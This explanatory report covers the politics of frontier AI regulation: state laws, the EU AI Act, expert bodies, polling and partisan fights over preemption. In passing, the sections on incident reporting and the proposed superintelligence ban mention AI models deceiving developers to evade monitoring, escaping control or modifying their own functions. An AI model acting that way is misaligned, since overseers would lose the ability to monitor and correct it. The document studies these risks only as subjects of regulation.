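# Public Contestation of Frontier AI Regulation and the Role of Expert Advisory Bodies

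## What is being decided, who decides it, and when does it become political?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws mostly concern very large harms, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human directs, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Until about 2024, officials, companies and a small circle of researchers did most of the arguing over these rules. Voters, political parties, campaign groups and the news media have since joined in, and governments have often sought advice from expert panels during the debate. There is no known referendum on frontier AI regulation itself, so people contest it through legislatures, elections, lobbying and the press.

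### What the rules require

Lawmakers first have to decide which models a law covers. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models that are trained on broad data, can be adapted to many tasks, and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That count includes later fine-tuning of the same model, according to the full text archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

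New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The European Union's AI Act sets its computing threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure, so it covers more of them. In mid-2026 only a handful of models were above the American threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, but it is attractive because a developer can count it and can often tell before training starts whether the law will apply. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

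The mildest duty is to publish a safety framework. In California a large developer must explain how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, who reviews the decision to release the model, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer chooses the safeguards, but the state requires it to follow the framework it has published, and a breach can cost up to $1 million.

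Testing duties go further. California requires large developers to summarise their own risk assessments when they release a model and to disclose how far outsiders took part, but it does not require outside involvement. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. In the EU, providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers.

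Incident reporting covers what happens afterwards. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include deaths and injuries. They also include cases where nobody is hurt but a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The three state laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties, according to legal summaries from the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and the National Law Review (*Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

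| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
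| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under a licensing regime, a developer would need an authority's permission before releasing a model, whereas the state laws allow release as long as the developer makes the required disclosures. A ban would forbid training or releasing some class of model, whatever the safeguards. Neither the three state laws nor the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require a licence. The EU does prohibit particular uses of AI, and from 2 December 2026 the prohibitions cover systems that generate sexually explicit content of people without their consent. That prohibition depends on what a system does, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

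A main disagreement is whether disclosure is enough. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that disclosure is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The obvious worry is that developers are reporting on themselves, and Illinois's audits are meant to address it.

### Who decides

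In the American states, a legislature passes a bill and a governor signs or vetoes it. The governor can also negotiate amendments, as New York's Kathy Hochul did before signing the RAISE Act in December 2025. The final text followed three months later. These laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in the state can use. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states hold about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

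Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by statute, but it had not done so for frontier AI by the end of November 2026. The executive branch had tried a presidential order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House outline for legislation, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the administration has no power to preempt state law on its own. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband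 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopt them. The Commission's AI Office then supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. The United Nations has much less power. Its General Assembly can pass resolutions and set up panels, such as the 40-member scientific panel on AI it created in August 2025, but its resolutions do not bind companies, and a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it.

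### Bodies that advise, test and bind

Expert bodies exist in all of these places, with very different powers. An expert advisory body is a group that a government or institution appoints for its knowledge, to assess evidence or recommend action, but it cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. One example is the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024. The legislature praises the group's principles in the opening findings of Senate Bill 53, but those principles have legal force only where legislators wrote them into the bill's duties. The EU has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it considers dangerous, but the Commission decides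 whether to act.

A testing body examines the models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, employs researchers who test whether a model can, for instance, help someone break into a computer network. Its results may embarrass a developer or persuade a minister, but the government gave it no statutory power to stop a release.

A binding body can impose duties or penalties. The EU's AI Office became one on 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and fine developers of general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries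 of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules. California has no equivalent office, and its Attorney General has to sue to recover a penalty.

These roles can overlap. The AI Office both tests models and makes binding decisions. Illinois's auditors are private and cannot fine anyone, yet the law obliges large developers to hire them and publish a redacted version of their findings. WTOP News reports that TechNet, a technology industry coalition, objected during the debate that private actors would have to make highly subjective judgements. The difference in power still matters politically, because a company can ignore an advisory report or attack its authors but has to go to court to contest a fine.

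### What politicisation means and how researchers measure it

Political scientists use *politicisation* to mean the process by which a decision becomes a matter of public conflict. In everyday speech, the word is usually a complaint that somebody has brought politics into a question that should have stayed technical. Researchers use it neutrally, whether a party stirred up the conflict or many people turned out to have a stake in the decision.

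Hutter (2025), in *Game Changers*, a study of public debates about European integration, separates three components:

- *Salience* is how visible the issue is in public debate. (Surveys often use the same word for something else, the weight that voters give an issue.)
- *Actor expansion* is the entry of participants other than the government executive, such as opposition parties, companies and campaigners.
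- *Polarisation* is how far the participants take opposed positions.

Hutter counts experts as civil society actors, so an independent scientist who speaks to a newspaper adds to actor expansion, even if the scientist meant to calm the debate.

An earlier book by Hutter, Grande and Kriesi (2016), in *Politicising Europe*, introduced an index that combines the components:

**politicisation = salience × (polarisation + actor expansion)**

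The numbers come from reports in one quality newspaper in each of six countries (*The Times* in Britain). Coders read the reports from three weeks around each important date in a debate, such as the start of negotiations or the final vote. For every relevant sentence, they recorded who was taking a position and on what (or toward whom), then scored the position from −1 for rejection to +1 for support.

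Salience is the average number of coded articles per selected day. Actor expansion is the share of statements made by people outside the executive, including party leaders and members of parliament who hold no government post. Polarisation measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far apart the actors' positions are on six European issues, including the admission of new members and economic integration.

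For the debate over Britain's exit from the EU, which ended in the referendum of 2016, Hutter reports a salience of 2.47, a polarisation of 0.18 and an actor expansion of 0.71. That gives

2.47 × (0.18 + 0.71) = 2.47 × 0.89 ≈ 2.2.

The coders found about two and a half articles per selected day, and 71% of the statements came from outside the government. The debate's score is the highest among the 87 debates in the data, which run from the early 1970s to 2016 and have an average score of 0.28.

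The polarisation figure looks low for a vote that split the country, partly because scores were low across the whole set of debates, with an average of 0.10 and none above 0.42. The measure is also based on the positions that politicians and organisations took in one newspaper across six issues, not on how voters felt about each other.

The equation multiplies salience by the sum of the other two components, so a dispute that no newspaper covers scores zero, however bitter it is. Because those two components are added together, a prominent debate that involves many outsiders can score high with hardly any polarisation. Salience also has no upper limit, while the other two cannot exceed 1, so heavy coverage can dominate the score.

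The components should be kept apart because the index alone can make a more visible debate look like a fiercer one. Of the 12 debates in the data that ended in a referendum, Austria's on joining the EU, in 1994, had the highest salience (2.48) but a polarisation of only 0.10. Sweden's on adopting the euro, in 2003, had the lowest salience (0.49) and the highest polarisation (0.38). Yet Austria scores 1.45 on the index and Sweden only 0.61. Across all 87 debates, the correlation between salience and polarisation is just 0.36, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in step.

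The scores do not carry over to AI because they depend on the newspapers and dates that the researchers chose, and on issues specific to Europe. The components are still applicable, and frontier AI laws already show that some can be present without others. Illinois's bill drew public backing from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it regulates, while TechNet objected to its audit clause. A wide range of participants was therefore involved and at least one provision was in dispute, but the political parties hardly divided. The state House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, as Mondaq reports.

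In Utah the conflict was sharp, but it was between Republicans. Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill that cleared a House committee without dissent. The Republican White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

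## What do people want from AI regulation, and how much does it matter to them?

Fiefia's primary win does not show whether Utah's Republicans wanted his AI bill, or had even heard of it. Polls can help answer such questions, but they often fail to separate three things. A *preference* is the option someone picks from those on offer, such as yearly audits over no audits. *Intensity* is how strongly they feel about it. *Vote weight*, which pollsters call salience, is how much the issue affects their choice between candidates who also differ on other issues, such as prices and immigration. Someone can strongly want audits and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

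### A seven-country experiment on preferences

Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) studied preferences in a December 2025 conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose contents the researchers vary at random. Here each package was a hypothetical proposal for regulating AI. The eight possible proposals differed in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents saw two different proposals side by side, chose one, and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They each did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace,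 in policing and in war. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

The random draw allows a causal reading. Safety proposals came with government authority about as often as innovation proposals did, so if people choose the safety proposals more often, the other features cannot be the reason. The method also often makes people choose between safety and innovation, whereas an ordinary poll lets them endorse safety in one answer and innovation in the next.

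Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in three pairs out of seven. The figures imply that respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time when the purposes differed. They favoured government over technology firms, and international over national rules, by only about 3 points each.

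Countries differed a good deal. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative number means respondents leaned the other way, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
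| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In China and India the preference for safety nearly disappears. It may still be real, because both gaps are statistically significant without the survey weights. The weights correct for a shortage of less educated people in the online samples, and in India they count some respondents 17 times. Chinese respondents were the only ones to favour national rules, and they had the strongest preference for government authority. Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting technology firms develop the rules. Americans clearly preferred safety but had no preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the US government's approach, which stresses innovation, self-regulation and national freedom of action,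 is the furthest from what people want, including Americans.

The ratings come closer to measuring how strongly people felt, and they show a much weaker preference for safety. A safety purpose raised a proposal's average rating by only 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. All eight proposals had estimated average ratings between about 4.5 and 4.8, a little above the neutral midpoint of 4. People leaned towards safety when they had to choose, but on average they mildly supported the losing proposals too.

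Left–right ideology made hardly any difference to these choices. The researchers had expected left-leaning respondents to favor government authority more, but found only limited support for this. Views of AI mattered more. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly. The result on ideology calls for caution because the survey measured ideology with three questions, on income equality, public ownership and welfare, and did not ask which party people supported. Voters who are not divided by economic ideology may still follow their parties once the parties take opposing positions on AI regulation.

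Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. They had not planned this comparison, so its results are more tentative. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points larger. Legislators, officials and expert advisers mostly belong to the elite group. If they judge public opinion by the people around them, they may underestimate the public's demand for safety and overestimate its faith in government regulators.

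These results are indirect evidence about frontier AI, because the introductory texts mentioned call centres, facial recognition and attack drones, but nothing like a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Respondents also couldn't choose to have no regulation, and no proposal included a price. The preference for safety probably carries over to frontier AI, since it was between 12 and 14 points in all three fields. It is less certain that the other two preferences do, because respondents had no clear preference between government and firms for workplace AI, and their preference for international rules was two to three times as large for war as for the other fields.

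### What Americans tell pollsters

American polls address the subject more directly, but their results depend heavily on the answers offered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys from 2026. In every one, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the size of the positive group varied widely. Pew, which offered a middle answer, found 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% in between. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Evidently, many people who call AI good when they have to choose do not feel strongly about it.

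Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good, but about four in five Americans took neither extreme.

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, while only 19% said the pace was about right and 2% too slow. The polls were months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who find AI too fast are fairly settled in that view, and that some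 of those who call the pace "about right" have no opinion.

About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans were closer on what government should do. Most in each party thought it highly important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers.

In the autumn, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question was about a possibility, though, and only 38% were *very* concerned, while 35% were "somewhat" concerned. When Ipsos asked in October how great the risk was, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. In a Politico poll from September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%, according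 to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Across these three differently worded questions, roughly a third or slightly more of respondents were strongly worried, about half of the 73% who expressed any concern in Quinnipiac's poll.

Fewer polls cover rules for frontier developers. Quinnipiac came close, finding that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more specific, but the institute is an advocacy group. In June it gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. Requiring companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models beat both no regulation and a ban. The wording favored this requirement. As the institute explains, that option named biological weapons and loss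 of human control as dangers it would prevent, while the no-regulation option put all the responsibility on users. Quinnipiac's figures make the direction of the result believable, but the margins are probably inflated.

The same group found that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal it tested. Yet in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. These findings can be consistent, because a voter may want Congress to act but want to keep the state's law until it does.

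People also want conflicting things. In September, most Americans thought that the US must develop AI faster than China and also that development should slow down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Asking about each goal separately cannot show which one people would give up. In a December 2025 poll that made voters choose, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

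People agree less on who should be in charge, and the results depend a lot on which answers a poll offers. Voters in the Fox poll split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). The Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, asked who should determine the development of very advanced AI and included scientific organisations among the answers. International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations were the three most popular, and AI companies came fourth. The industry may have led narrowly in the Fox poll partly because the answers that Fox reported included no scientific body or specialist regulator.

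A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how much public policy debates about AI should focus on science and how much on the public's values. Respondents gave science 57% and values 42%. This is somewhat encouraging for expert advisers, because respondents wanted expertise to count for more than half, but they did not want to leave the matter to experts.

### How much weight the issue carries in a vote

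Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac in September that they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This mostly measures what voters prefer rather than how much AI would affect their vote, because the question describes two candidates only by their views on AI. In a real election, voters choose between a Democrat and a Republican, and most already have strong feelings about that choice.

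Exit polls are better evidence of how much an issue matters because they ask people who have just voted about an actual choice. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House of Representatives, including 23% who called it crucial. It still came last of the five issues listed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters, and the cost of living for 89%.

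The 56% figure comes from a question that combines data centres and AI. A voter who cares about only one of them has no way to say so and will probably just say yes. If 50% of voters cared about data centres, 10% cared about AI itself and 4% cared about both, the total would be 50 + 10 − 4 = 56%. The total would also be 56% if 20% cared about data centres, 45% cared about AI and 9% cared about both. The published figure fits either case, but the two cases have very different implications for a legislator with a frontier AI bill.

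Data centres may account for much of it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that the network's own exit poll found AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. So a poll can produce a figure of roughly this size without treating AI as a separate subject. The dispute was also unusually concrete, with restrictions on data centres on the ballot in dozens of places that day.

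People mostly oppose data centres for local reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed building them in their communities. When people were asked for reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports a similar order in a New York Times/Siena poll, with 32% naming water or the environment and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI.

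Opposition to data centres is linked to views of AI, however. CBS found that opposition to a nearby data centre came from voters who thought AI did more harm than good, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Alex Roark, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, told Broadband Breakfast that the backlash was about the concentration of power in a few hands, which a data centre makes visible. If so, someone who complains about noise and water may also be objecting to the companies behind the building. The August survey can't rule this out, because people tend to give the first reason that comes to mind. But even a voter who resents AI companies may have no opinion on audits or incident reports.

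An exit poll's closed list of issues also affects the answers, because it reminds voters of subjects they might never have raised themselves. If voters rate each issue separately, they can call all of them crucial. NBC's voters plainly called more than one issue crucial, since the figures for the top two alone add up to 179%. Ranking makes voters choose between issues. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among voters' concerns, according to the Free Press Journal. The New York Times/Siena poll likewise found that data centres were not a priority for most voters.

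Opposition to data centres may have helped the Democrats, according to the report on the August survey. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the cause could run the other way, because many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres and some of their supporters may have picked up the view from them. Other factors also influenced the election much more. CBS News (2026) describes it as a referendum on Trump and reports that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats.

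The clearest example of a preference that had little influence on voting comes from Republicans in the CBS exit poll. Most of them opposed a new data centre in their area, but as a group they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

Frontier rules affect most voters' lives less directly than a building down the road. None of these exit polls included a question about them, so the 56% is at most a loose upper limit on how many voters had them in mind, and the true share is probably far lower. A better test would be a conjoint experiment in which respondents choose between candidates rather than proposals, so that a position on frontier AI competes with party, prices and immigration. For now, the most useful political fact in the polls may be how few people oppose regulation. Only 9% opposed independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll, and 8% told Annenberg that government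 had done too much to regulate AI. A legislator therefore risks few votes by supporting frontier rules, though quietly blocking them may not lose many either.

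## How has AI regulation come to divide political parties?

If few voters choose candidates based on their positions on frontier AI, legislators are fairly free to choose their own. Legislators usually follow their party, but at first neither American party had a settled position on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this early period using a survey of state legislators and records of AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022. They argue that AI was not inherently bipartisan, and that Republicans and Democrats could work together on a bill until something in it raised an existing partisan dispute.

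### Four triggers

The researchers name four features of a bill that can set off such a quarrel:

- The *problem definition* is what the sponsors say has gone wrong. Both parties disliked secret algorithms, but claims of racial bias split them.
- The *policy tool* is what the bill makes people do. A duty to notify job applicants met less resistance than a duty to report their race to the state.
- The *stakeholders* are the people who turn up to argue. When business associations face civil rights groups, legislators can easily guess which side their party is on.
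- The *policy subsystem* is the established field that the bill falls into, such as insurance or criminal justice, where the parties may have fought for decades.

AI cuts across so many fields that a bill's sponsor can often choose which one the bill falls under. The researchers call this *subsystem shopping*. Venue shopping, a better-known tactic, instead means picking the institution or piece of legislation that gives a proposal its best chance.

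In 2019 Idaho passed a law on software that scores defendants to help courts decide whom to release before trial. The Republican sponsor's first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents replied that the bias was imaginary. The sponsor then dropped the requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see how the software produced its scores. A civil liberties lobbyist described the state's earlier trouble with an algorithm for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. That moved the discussion from crime to the government's use of AI, and the bill passed unanimously. The trade association for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail, had also helped draft it.

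The four case studies cover five votes.

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open the workings of pretrial scoring software to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Get job applicants' consent before AI reviews their video interviews | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an interview | A small group of Republicans against |
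| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their own algorithms and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

The two Colorado votes are the main evidence that experts can calm a dispute. In the insurance debate, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified on one side and ten insurance associations on the other. No academics testified. A year later, six academics testified on facial recognition, more than any other type of witness, and all of them supported the restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for the facial recognition bill, although it was stricter.

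Jacobson and colleagues conclude that deference to nonpartisan experts helped keep early AI bills bipartisan. That is plausible, but the Colorado bills differed in other ways too. The facial recognition bill restricted government agencies rather than private firms and covered both schools and policing, and an association of police chiefs favoured a pause. The academics also all agreed with each other, and legislators who hear experts disagree may follow the ones their party likes.

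The survey also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them, and both parties placed academics second on average for the ethical and social side of AI. The parties disagreed much more over policy tools. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own capacity and expertise in AI.

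These numbers come from a very small sample. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got 129 replies, a response rate of about 2%, from 44 states, not including California or Texas. Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats. With groups this small, chance could plausibly explain a gap between the parties of less than roughly 18 points, so the survey could easily miss a real disagreement. The gaps over tools are wide enough to take more seriously. The case studies include only laws that passed, so they leave out any bill that failed because the parties disagreed.

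Even when the parties voted together, they may have agreed less than it appeared. The researchers warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept a notification rule to prevent stronger rules, while Democrats accept it as a first step towards them.

None of these laws dealt with frontier models. By the end of 2024, though, Leicht (2024) was already warning in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that frontier safety was picking up partisan associations. In the United States, President Biden's executive order and the AI Safety Institute he had set up were vulnerable to attack from his opponents. The Trump administration has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

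### Preemption splits the Republicans

Congress then considered whether states should be able to regulate AI at all, a question that cut across those associations. In 2025 the Republican senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of his party's budget bill. According to Axios (2025), some Republican senators objected because their own states had AI laws they valued and because the provision put popular internet grants at risk. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators also opposed it.

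Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, first negotiated with Cruz. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, their compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, but it collapsed during the final round of amendments. Blackburn then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025, with Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, casting the only vote against.

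The Senate was less united than that count suggests. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium, and any other senator who liked the idea could see that it had already lost, so the vote doesn't show how many Republicans would have accepted the five-year version. The senators' arguments show the division more clearly. Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", as MeriTalk reported, and she wanted federal laws on children's safety and privacy in place before states lost their powers. Cruz blamed the defeat partly on left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI". In the terms of the trigger model, Blackburn had made AI a child protection issue, on which many Republicans are happy to regulate companies, while Cruz had tried to make it a culture war issue, on which they would be expected to side against California.

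Republicans in Congress tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. This was venue shopping more than subsystem shopping, since the sponsors were looking for a bill that Congress had to pass.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and set up the litigation task force. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, a condition much like the one that had bothered Republican senators in July. Some MAGA Republicans joined Democrats in opposing the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress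 With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Utah is the clearest case of state Republicans resisting Republicans in Washington. At a panel in December 2026, Doug Fiefia said he would bring back the bill that the White House had opposed, and he criticised a federal proposal to suspend state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Yet Fiefia also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. So he disagrees with Washington partly because he wants to leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and partly because Congress has failed to write frontier rules of its own.

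### The bargain that splits the Democrats

The three-year proposal dates from 4 June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build models but could still regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

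Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the draft. Within hours, a formal House Democratic commission on AI rejected it, as did labour unions and consumer groups, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics said this was hard to distinguish from abolishing those laws. Democrats on both sides wanted duties for frontier developers, but they disagreed about whether a federal audit was worth giving up what the states had already won.

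Democrats in state government have not always favoured stricter rules. In May, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI Act with one that relies mainly on notices. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original act, but no court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

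Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into smaller bills because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved much of the package in July, but nothing had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

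The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Halting a company's work is among the strongest regulatory powers. That a leading House Republican proposed it doesn't fit well with the idea that strong tools drive Republicans away. The narrow condition and the subject probably made the power easier for a Republican to support. Stopping an imminent catastrophe looks more like national security than business regulation, and Republicans have long trusted the executive with security.

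### The ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and presented the details on 23 September.

The bill combines a ban with a licensing regime. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and it would pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

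The scope of the ban depends on what counts as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and to systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word usually refers to systems well beyond human ability, and the lower threshold of matching people on a broad range of tasks could cover some models that companies already sell. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban also extends to "precursor" traits, including the capacity to help design biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. The bill could therefore make a model illegal for being capable of deception, whereas California only requires developers to report certain cases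 of it.

Even some people who share the sponsors' fears have hesitated over the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. But several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

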